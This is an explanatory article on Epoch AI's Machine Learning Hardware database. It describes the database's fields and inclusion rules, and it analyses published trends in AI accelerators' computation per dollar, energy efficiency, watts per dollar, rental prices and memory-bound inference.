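# Epoch AI's Machine Learning Hardware Database and the Trends Drawn from It

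## What the database records and how to read an entry

Epoch AI's Machine Learning Hardware database is a free public catalogue of AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. These include graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each row gives a chip's maker, release date, speed, memory and power rating, as well as its price if Epoch AI could find one. Researchers fit trends to these rows to estimate how quickly the price and energy use of computation are falling. Forecasters then use these rates to predict how much computing power AI developers will have and when AI might reach a given level of ability.

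Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that collects data on AI and forecasts its development. It publishes the database under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), so anyone may reuse the data with credit. The data can be downloaded as a spreadsheet file, which the institute updates daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024). The database now covers over 180 chips. The latest update listed in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, is dated 19 November 2026.

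### From 47 chips to more than 180

The database began as a table that researchers compiled for Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). It listed the specifications of 47 accelerators used in notable machine learning experiments since 2010. The researchers compared these with 1,948 general GPUs from an older dataset. The study estimated growth rates for speed, price, power and memory, and the team put the 47-chip table online.

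Epoch AI launched the public database in October 2024 with over 100 accelerators. It added more than 75 accelerators during 2024, according to its *2024 Impact Report*. Some of the data came from Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise's report on US export controls on advanced chips, which Rahman and Owen acknowledge in the database's documentation.

### Which chips get in

The hardware database lists chips that developers are known to have used to train the models in Epoch AI's separate database of notable AI models. The hardware database also includes GPUs and TPUs that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning, according to its home page, *Machine learning hardware*. A chip with no documented training run can still be included if its maker clearly built it for AI, which Epoch AI judges from the product description, the number formats the chip supports, or its membership of a family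 already in the database. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips of ordinary computers, are excluded, although the documentation still lists "CPU" as a possible value of the type field.

Training records are an incomplete basis for a list of chips, because many developers do not disclose their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epoch AI has training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its notable-models database. The paper's own audit of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found no sign of the training chip for at least 40% of them. These gaps probably have little effect on which chips are listed, since one disclosed training run is enough to add a chip. They are likely to have more effect on the column that names the models trained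 on each chip. The entry for Nvidia's A100 names dozens, including GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, but a short list for a chip may only mean that its users did not disclose their hardware.

The inclusion rule also favours powerful chips. In 2023 Epoch AI found that the 47 accelerators it had catalogued were consistently among the best hardware available, in part because AI developers pick the most powerful chips they can get. The accelerators' speed in 32-bit arithmetic still grew at almost the same rate as that of general GPUs. This gives some support for using the database to measure growth, though it may overstate the performance of a typical chip in a given year.

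The count of 180 chips treats each product variant as a separate chip. Nvidia's H100 has one row for the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot (PCIe) and another for the version on Nvidia's own server module (SXM5). The older V100 has at least four rows. A regression that treats every row alike therefore gives extra weight to designs that came in many versions.

### Where the numbers come from, and where there are none

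Epoch AI takes technical specifications from manufacturers' datasheets, and prices from hardware catalogues, price archives and news reports. Many cells are empty, either because Epoch AI found no figure or because the field does not apply to that chip, and a blank cell looks the same in both cases.

Price is the weakest field. Of the 47 chips in the 2023 table, all had a memory size, 45 had a speed for 32-bit arithmetic, and 43 had both that speed and a power rating. Only 33 had a usable price, even after the researchers filled some gaps with cloud rental rates. Coverage was still thin in October 2025, when the extract used for Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025) listed only 51 GPUs with both a price and a 32-bit speed. Nvidia made 47 of them. The newest is AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, so the extract omits Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began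 shipping in volume in late 2024. A price trend drawn from this extract therefore mostly reflects Nvidia's products up to 2023.

Our World in Data deliberately leaves TPUs out of the extract, but they would be hard to include anyway. Google long kept its TPUs for its own data centres and for cloud customers who rent them by the hour, and Amazon has done the same with its Trainium chips. Chips that aren't sold openly have no release price, so analysts have to use a substitute. In 2023 Epoch AI took Google Cloud's rental rates and assumed that 40% was profit. In a later analysis of chip sales, it estimated what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that this second method favours TPUs, because an outside buyer would probably pay more than Google does. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which may eventually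 give the database real prices.

### The A100, field by field

To illustrate its fields, Epoch AI uses the Nvidia A100 SXM4 40 GB, a data-centre GPU released on 14 May 2020 and one of the most popular chips in machine learning. These are the values that matter most for the trends:

| Field | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|
| FP64 performance | 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| FP32 performance | 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
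| FP16 performance, without tensor cores | 7.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| TF32 performance, with tensor cores | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| FP16/BF16 performance, with tensor cores | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| INT8 performance | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ OP/s |
| INT4 performance | blank |
| Total Processing Performance | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ bit-OP/s |
| Memory size | 40 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 × 10¹² bytes per second |
| Thermal design power | 400 W |
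| Release price | $15,000 |

**Number formats.** A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which is how computers store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. For integers (whole numbers), the unit is OP/s. A format's name usually gives its type and its length in bits: FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point number, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer. BF16 is Google's variant of the 16-bit floating-point format. TF32 is an Nvidia format that has 19 bits, despite its name. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but need less memory and circuitry. Halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI models tolerate low precision well, so developers have moved steadily from 32 bits to 16, 8 and even 4.

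**Tensor cores.** AI work consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Since 2017 chipmakers have added circuits called tensor cores that do only this. The A100 has 432 of them, and in 16-bit arithmetic they are four times as fast as its ordinary cores. Shorter numbers and tensor cores together make the A100's tensor-FP16 figure sixteen times its FP32 figure. Across the chips in the 2023 study, the average ratio was about eight.

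**Peak performance.** These speeds are all peak rates from the manufacturer's datasheet. Real workloads run slower, and the 2023 report gives the usual range for AI training as 20% to 70% of peak. For the A100 in tensor-FP16, that would be about 6 × 10¹³ to 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

**Total Processing Performance (TPP).** With six speeds for one chip, comparisons between chips depend on which speed the analyst picks. TPP is one way around this. For each format, Epoch AI multiplies the peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, and it keeps the highest product. For the A100, tensor-FP16 gives

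3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 16 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second,

and INT8 gives the same result, since 6.2 × 10¹⁴ × 8 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁵. Ordinary FP32 gives only 6.1 × 10¹⁴, so it drops out. The two leading formats tie because the A100 does exactly twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. A chip therefore gains nothing in TPP merely by doing twice as many operations on numbers half the size. The price of this neatness is an assumption that one 16-bit operation is worth two 8-bit ones, which may or may not hold for a particular AI model.

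**Memory size and bandwidth.** Size is how much data the chip's main memory holds, and bandwidth is how fast data moves between that memory and the processor. At 1.6 × 10¹² bytes per second, the A100 can read its entire 40 GB in about a fortieth of a second. In that time its tensor cores could do almost eight trillion operations, or roughly 190 for every byte read. When a task requires fewer operations per byte than that, the cores are idle part of the time while data is read from memory.

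**Thermal design power (TDP)** is the heat, in watts, that the cooling system must be able to carry away. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so analysts use TDP to approximate power draw. Power can briefly exceed TDP but on average runs below it, and chip designers build in different safety margins, so Epoch AI advises against using TDP for exact comparisons.

The **release price** is in nominal dollars of the release year and excludes bulk discounts. Users have to adjust for inflation themselves. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, converts prices to 2024 dollars using the US consumer price index, for lack of an index specific to AI hardware. The field also holds a single number, although prices change over time and large buyers negotiate. The database lists a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, while Epoch AI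 put the typical price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025 in its analysis of chip sales.

### From an entry to a ratio

Two divisions turn the A100's row into the quantities that the trends track. Price-performance is peak performance over price:

3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ $15,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

Energy efficiency is peak performance over TDP:

3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ 400 W ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt.

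The second result is also the number of operations the chip performs per joule of energy, since a watt is one joule per second.

Both ratios depend on the number format. In FP32, the same A100 at the same price delivers 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, a sixteenth of the tensor-FP16 figure. In INT8 it delivers 4.1 × 10¹⁰ OP/s per dollar, and in TPP, 3.3 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. All of these figures are valid, but comparing two chips or two studies only makes sense if both use the same format or measure.

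A second trap lies in the units. FLOP/s per dollar describes the speed that a dollar buys. Some authors report FLOP per dollar, the total amount of computation that a dollar buys over the chip's working life, and for that they must assume how long the chip lasts. The 2023 report assumed two years, or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. An A100 running at peak for all that time would deliver

2.1 × 10¹⁰ × 6.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

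This counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, and it assumes the chip runs at peak for two years, which no chip does. At 40% of peak, the figure would be about 5 × 10¹⁷. Under a fixed lifetime, the two measures grow at the same rate, so either one gives the same trend. Their levels differ by a factor of 63 million, so copying a level from a study that uses one measure into a study that uses the other would cause a large error.

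### Growth rates and doubling times

Authors express the trends sometimes as a percentage per year and sometimes as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᵀ. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year. With annual growth *g* = 0.36, the doubling time is *T* = 0.693 / 0.307 ≈ 2.3 years. Converting 2.3 years back with *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1 gives 35%, so a one-percentage-point difference between two publications may be due only to rounding. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, offers a third unit, orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is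 the base-10 logarithm of 1 + *g*. Growth of 36% a year is 0.13 orders of magnitude per year.

Annual growth rates that look similar can imply very different doubling times. When Epoch AI launched the database, it said raw operations per second were growing by around 20% a year, without specifying a number format or period. That rate implies a doubling every 3.8 years, while Rahman's 36% a year implies one every 2.3 years. Over a decade, the first rate would multiply speed by about 6 and the second by about 22.

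## How fast computation per dollar has grown

Since 2022, researchers have estimated that computation per dollar grows by between 26% and 49% a year. It doubles in about three years at the slower rate and in 1.7 years at the faster one. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different chips, use different prices and measure speed in different number formats.

Three studies fit a trend line through a catalogue of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) covered GPUs in general, and its 2023 hardware report covered AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covered only NVIDIA's data-centre products. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) compared only flagship chips. In 2026, Epoch AI averaged over the chips customers bought each quarter.

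| Study | Chips | Price | Inflation | Number format | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Prices from two older GPU datasets | No adjustment stated | FP32 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | Release price, or cloud rent less an assumed profit | Adjusted, index not named | FP32 | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Nvidia flagships | One eighth of an eight-GPU server | Producer price index for the data industry | Not given in the method note | About 30% |
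| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, bought 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase price | Consumer price index | TPP | 49% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Release price | None | FP16, with tensor cores once available | 41% |

### Regressions on chip catalogues

For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two datasets, removed duplicates and dropped chips from before 2006. That left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Using regression, the team estimated that their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval: 2.24 to 2.72). It also estimated doubling times for two subsets. The doubling time was 2.07 years (growth of 40% a year) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train landmark AI models, and 2.95 years (26% a year) for the 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in their month of release.

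The sample included only 26 AI chips, and the interval for their doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the general rate. AI laboratories had also been spending more on top GPUs over time, which would steepen the trend line even if the hardware improved at its usual pace. The authors therefore did not conclude that AI chips were improving faster than other GPUs. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

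The 2023 report found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years across 33 AI chips, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For chips without a sale price, Epoch AI used Google Cloud's rental rates from 3 July 2023. Rents for older chips had probably fallen by then, so this method may have made those chips look cheaper than they were when new. If so, the true growth rate was somewhat higher than the report's estimate.

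Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their data end before Nvidia's Blackwell generation and they measure 32-bit (FP32) speed, which developers rely on less and less. In a later comment on the forum version of *Trends in GPU price-performance*, one of its authors wrote that FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML". The author had come to think that effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

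Del Sozzo and colleagues extended the catalogue method to 2025. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, using tensor-core performance instead of ordinary-core performance for chips that had tensor cores. They found that performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 41% a year. Their prices are nominal, so the rate after inflation would be a few points higher. When they kept only the fastest chip of each year, growth was two to three points lower because launch prices rose by 23% a year, compared with 15% for the whole range.

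### Flagship chips in their servers

A data-centre GPU is of little use without a server and fast links to other GPUs. In the 2024 comparison, Epoch AI therefore priced each GPU at one-eighth of what a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, cost when the chip was released. It converted these prices to dollars of October 2022, when the H100 came out. Price-performance improved by around 30% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years.

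This price is closer than the price of a bare chip to what a buyer must spend. Including the server lowers every chip's performance per dollar, but it changes the growth rate only if server costs and chip prices rise at different rates. The main weakness is the small sample. Nvidia has released only a few flagship chips, so one unusual price can noticeably shift the result.

### What buyers got for their money

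Catalogue studies give a chip that hardly anyone bought as much weight as one that sold in the millions. The 2026 study avoids this by adding up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar in quarter *Q* = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where *i* runs over the 24 chips with both sales and price data. Price times units is spending, so the result equals the average of the chips' individual TPP per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

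Epoch AI's published table makes it possible to check the result. It gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, along with spending in billions of 2025 dollars. In the first quarter of 2023, the rows are the A100, the H100 and its successor the H200 combined, and a group of other chips:

(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) ÷ 3.78 ≈ 0.92.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, they are the H100/H200, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300, Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPU v6e and the others:

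(1.00 × 0.61 + 1.76 × 15.51 + 2.33 × 32.03 + 4.38 × 1.34 + 5.88 × 1.63 + 2.42 × 9.00) ÷ 60.12 ≈ 2.32.

The average rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's headline rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly averages in the table also gives 49%.

The fitted line is steeper because growth was uneven. The average fell to 0.87 in mid-2023 and had reached only 0.98 by the second quarter of 2024. It then rose to 1.29 by the end of 2024 and 2.27 by the third quarter of 2025, as Blackwell chips took over. The line that best fits all twelve points starts at about 0.71, well below the true starting value, and triples to about 2.14.

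The 49% therefore describes a single change of chip generation, spread over the years around it. By the last quarter, the two Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending and the average had almost stopped rising. If the average had stayed at 2.32 throughout 2026, the same fit over sixteen quarters would give about 41%. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the quarters, which does not account for how many generation changes the period happens to include.

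Epoch AI found a similar rate in a comparison over a longer period. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 49% a year. However, this period includes the arrival of tensor cores, a jump that chipmakers may not be able to repeat.

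### Chips priced at cost

The 2026 study measures price differently for different companies. Nvidia's prices include its high profit margin, while Google's and Amazon's are estimates of what they pay their manufacturing partners. This helps explain why the TPU v6e scores 5.88 and the GB300 only 2.33. If chips priced at cost had taken a growing share of spending, the average would have risen even without technical progress.

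A simple test is to leave those chips out and use only the table's named Nvidia rows, which are the A100, the H100/H200, the GB200, the GB300 and the H20, a version for the Chinese market. Their average rises from 0.75 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2.13 in the last quarter of 2025, or 46% a year. A line fitted to all twelve quarters gives 48% a year.

The objection is therefore right about the level of price-performance but makes little difference to its growth. The test is rough because the "other" group it removes also includes chips sold at market prices, such as AMD's. But that group and the Google and Amazon rows together fell from 31% to 20% of spending over the period, so a shift towards chips priced at cost cannot have driven the rise.

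### How the number format changes the answer

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives two figures for growth in computation per dollar that seem to conflict. The first is a seventeenfold gain from the P100 of 2016 to the H100 of 2022, or 60% a year. The second is a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years across chip generations, or 32% a year, which would give only a fivefold gain over the same six years.

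The overview does not name the format behind the factor of seventeen, but the numbers allow a good guess. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100 ($34,000 against $5,700), so it must be about 100 times as fast. Its 8-bit speed is 1,980 trillion operations per second. A hundredth of that is about 20 trillion, which is roughly the P100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison thus appears to set 8-bit operations on the new chip against 16-bit operations on the old one. Using the same format for both gives very different results:

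| Format on the H100 | Format on the P100 | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 16-bit | 17 times | 60% |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 16-bit | 8.5 times | 43% |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 32-bit | 1.1 times | 2% |

The move to 8 bits accounts for a little over half of the gap between 60% and 32%. Tensor cores can account for the rest, since the P100 had none. Without tensor cores or lower-precision numbers, the H100 gives hardly more computation per dollar than the P100, which is six years older. The 2.5-year doubling time matches the 32-bit regressions of 2022 and 2023, which covered many kinds of GPU.

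Researchers disagree about whether tensor cores belong in the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including Epoch AI's, understated progress by tracking tensor-core speeds separately from ordinary ones. When they combine the two, the raw 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grows by 62% a year, which is 26 to 37 percentage points above the rates they cite from some earlier analyses. The combined rate better describes what AI developers gained, because they did switch to tensor cores. It is a less convincing guide to the future, because it turns a one-time switch into a yearly rate. Shorter number formats raise the same problem, since there is little or no room left to shrink them further, according to Epoch AI's overview.

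Even TPP does not fully solve this, because it treats formats equally only when halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300, is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to figures Del Sozzo and colleagues took from Nvidia's specifications. Its TPP is therefore the 4-bit figure of 5.6 × 10¹⁶, while the 8-bit format would give only 3.6 × 10¹⁶. If the GB300 has the same ratio, rating it at 8 bits would cut its score in the sales study from 2.33 to about 1.5 and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%. The headline rate thus depends partly on how many buyers can use 4-bit arithmetic.

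Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts for a general audience, uses FP32 throughout its series on GPU performance per dollar because the format allows consistent comparisons across hardware. In Steven Ponce's redrawn version of the chart, the best available chip improves from about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, a hundredfold rise, or about 39% a year.

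AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, tops that chart, with around forty times as much FP32 computation per dollar as the A100. Yet Epoch AI reported in 2023 that another consumer card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, offers about ten times the Radeon's price-performance in 4-bit arithmetic. Measuring every chip in the same format makes it possible to compare chips from 2008 and 2022, but it is a poor guide to which chip is the best value for AI. Our World in Data notes that modern training uses faster, less precise formats.

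### What rents show that release prices miss

Rents are the best public evidence of how a chip's market price moves after its release, because many AI developers rent their chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about one-year H100 contracts. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and the price history published with it show the typical range falling from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, the usual pattern for an ageing chip.

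The typical contract rent then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The firm attributes the rise to surging demand for AI agents and image and video generation, and to a steep rise in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Sing Tao Daily (星島日報, 2026) reports in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* that by 22 November 2026, H100 rents were up nearly 60% from a year earlier. A dollar therefore rented over a third less H100 time than it had a year before, although the chip's release price and specifications had not changed.

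Shortages can also cancel a newer chip's advantage in performance per dollar. Citing the trading platform Ornn, Jeong (정, 2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* that in early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a Blackwell-generation B200 for $6.75. The B200 cost about twice as much to rent and is a little over twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so renters paid nearly the same per operation on either chip. At the purchase prices in the 2026 sales study, by contrast, the Blackwell-generation GB200 offers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100.

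Rental figures also depend on what is being measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. The market can also change quickly. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that retail prices for consumer cards had risen 35% in three months.

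Strong demand for old chips also affects the total computation a purchase yields. Tom's Hardware reports in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029. That would give them a working life of nine years, compared with the two years assumed in the 2023 report. A chip that runs for nine years does four and a half times as much work for its purchase price as one retired after two, before counting electricity and repairs. If owners keep each new generation longer than the last, lifetime computation per dollar will grow faster than any of the rates above.

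## Computation per watt, and what datasheets leave out

A chip that runs for nine years uses electricity the whole time, so buyers care about computation per watt as well as per dollar. Based on datasheet figures, computation per watt has grown by 26% to 40% a year, depending on which chips and which number format researchers choose. In working systems, power use differs moderately from the datasheet figures, and speed differs enormously.

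### Two rates for energy efficiency

For its 2023 report, Epoch AI divided peak FP32 speed by TDP for 43 AI chips. It found that energy efficiency grew 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years (interval: 2.7 to 3.3). For general GPUs, the doubling time was 2.7 years. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs grew faster, at 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Meta's in-house MTIA chip had the highest tensor-FP16 efficiency, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, compared with up to 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100.

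The number format could account for the whole gap. A chip has the same TDP for all formats, so its tensor-FP16 efficiency is its FP32 efficiency times the ratio of its tensor-FP16 speed to its FP32 speed. That ratio averaged about 8 in the 2023 sample but was about 15 for the H100, probably because more of the circuitry in newer chips is tensor cores. If the ratio doubled every six and a half years, growth of 26% a year in FP32 efficiency would become 40% in tensor-FP16. Designers cannot keep shifting circuitry to tensor cores forever, and the ratio did not rise from the A100 (16) to the H100.

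The choice of chips probably matters too. Rahman tracked the leading chips, while the regression gave all 43 chips equal weight. A chip like the MTIA, which Meta designs for its own workloads, can set an efficiency record without making the typical chip more efficient.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because 40% annual growth means a doubling every 2.1 years, while a doubling every 2.7 years means annual growth of 29%. The 2.7-year figure may come from the 2023 result for general GPUs.

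The overview's own example supports the lower rate. Computation per watt roughly tripled in the four years between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and its B200 (2024), a gain of about 32% a year (3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32). The H100 came almost two and a half years after the A100 and raised the figure from 7.8 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, or 28% a year. Roughly 30% a year therefore describes Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2020 better than 40% does. It is also close to the 34% a year that AI supercomputers gained.

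### What the chip draws and what the building draws

The share of its TDP that a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on several accelerators running language models. During text generation, Nvidia's GPUs and Intel's Gaudi drew 45% to 60% of their TDP, while AMD's MI300 and chips from the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75% to 100%.

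Differences of this size can overturn a comparison based on datasheets. For the same peak speed, the MI300's rated power is 0.81 times the H100's. With the measured shares, it would draw 1.0 to 1.8 times as much power as the H100 while generating text, so it would be more efficient only if it produced more text.

The power measurements are not fully comparable across makers. The team read the GPUs' power use from the chips' own sensors, but measured Cerebras and SambaNova hardware at the power supply of a whole system or rack, which feeds more than the chip. Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi hardware also drew 10% to 60% more power than the GPUs when idle, a difference that TDP figures don't show.

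TDP also excludes the power used by the server's other processors and memory, the network, power conversion and cooling. GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that share, an A100 running at its full 400 W would need about 1,000 W of data-centre power, which lowers its efficiency from 7.8 × 10¹¹ to 3.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt.

As long as the 40% share stays constant, efficiency grows at the same rate for the chip and the building. If operators raised the share to 50% over five years, the building's efficiency would grow 4 to 5% a year on top of the chips' gains.

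### Watts per dollar

Epoch AI's overview also contains a claim with large consequences for electricity demand. It holds that the watts consumed per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. The reasoning rests on a simple identity:

watts per dollar = (FLOP/s per dollar) ÷ (FLOP/s per watt).

If price-performance grows by a fraction *p* a year and energy efficiency by *e*, watts per dollar change by a factor of (1 + *p*) / (1 + *e*). When the two rates are equal, the factor is 1. With the 49% a year from the 2026 sales study and Rahman's 40%, it is 1.49 / 1.40 ≈ 1.06, so each dollar buys 6% more watts every year. Other pairs of published rates give quite different answers:

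| Growth in computation per dollar | Growth in computation per watt | Change in watts per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (chips sold, 2023–2025) | 40% (leading chips) | +6% |
| 49% (chips sold, 2023–2025) | 29% (2.7-year doubling) | +15% |
| 39% (AI chips, 2023 report) | 26% (AI chips, 2023 report) | +10% |
| 32% (general GPUs, 2023 report) | 29% (general GPUs, 2023 report) | +2% |
| 30% (Nvidia flagships) | 40% (leading chips) | −7% |

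The power drawn by the hardware that a given budget buys would rise by a little over a third in five years if it grew 6% a year, and would double if it grew 15% a year.

Most of this spread is an artefact. Performance appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so watts per dollar is TDP divided by price. It cannot depend on the number format, and any difference from measuring one rate in TPP and the other in tensor-FP16 is spurious. The two pairs from the 2023 report are the soundest in the table, since each uses one format and a similar set of chips. They suggest that watts per dollar is rising slowly.

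At its release price, the A100 had 27 watts of TDP per thousand dollars. The H100, with a TDP of about 700 W, had 21 at its release price of $34,000 and 27 at its typical 2025 price of $26,000 (all in nominal dollars). The H100's figure rose to match the A100's only because its price fell, so changes in Nvidia's profit margin can shift watts per dollar as much as engineering does.

"Roughly flat" is a fair summary of this evidence, so power demand grows roughly in line with spending. Buyers spent about $60 billion on chips in the last quarter of 2025. At 27 watts per thousand dollars, that is 1.6 gigawatts of chips, or about 4 gigawatts of data-centre power if the chips use 40% of it. Epoch AI estimated the total power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at that time.

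The power that new chips need keeps growing because buyers add computing capacity much faster than efficiency improves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power that new chips need grows by a factor of 2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8 a year. If it improves 1.3-fold, the factor is about 1.9.

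### Why memory can set the speed

Peak performance is a chip's speed when it never has to wait for data. In the 2023 sample of 47 chips, memory size and memory bandwidth each doubled only about every four years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. Over a decade at those rates, speed would rise 20-fold and bandwidth less than sixfold. To run at peak speed, a chip would have to do 3.6 times as many operations on every byte it reads.

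Text generation runs into it directly. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, gives the example of Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, serving one user on an H100:

1. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 14 GB.
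2. The H100 reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 4.2 milliseconds. That caps the output at about 240 tokens per second.
3. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. At the H100's peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, these take 0.014 milliseconds.

The arithmetic circuits are therefore busy about 1/300 of the time. If the chip draws half its TDP, in line with Golden and colleagues' measurements, it does about 1/150 as much computation per joule as its datasheet figures imply.

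Operators recover much of this loss by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every user's next token, so extra users add arithmetic but no further reading. In the example, with about 300 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights.

A chip serving a language model usually runs out of memory before it has enough requests to use its full arithmetic capacity. Besides the model's weights, it must store intermediate results for all the text so far in each request and read them again at every step. For Llama 2 7B, these results take about half a megabyte per token, or 1 GB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for the weights and about 60 such conversations. Reading all of this takes 24 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes less than 1 millisecond. Newer models store less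 per token, but AI agents working through long tasks accumulate far longer texts.

In the phase called prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together and use each weight many times per read from memory, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Generating new tokens is called decode. A chip's real speed depends on the mix of prefill and decode in its workload.

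Serving more users at once also makes each of them wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a test of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 system by the industry consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Total output differed 61-fold on the same type of hardware, so neither figure alone describes the system's speed.

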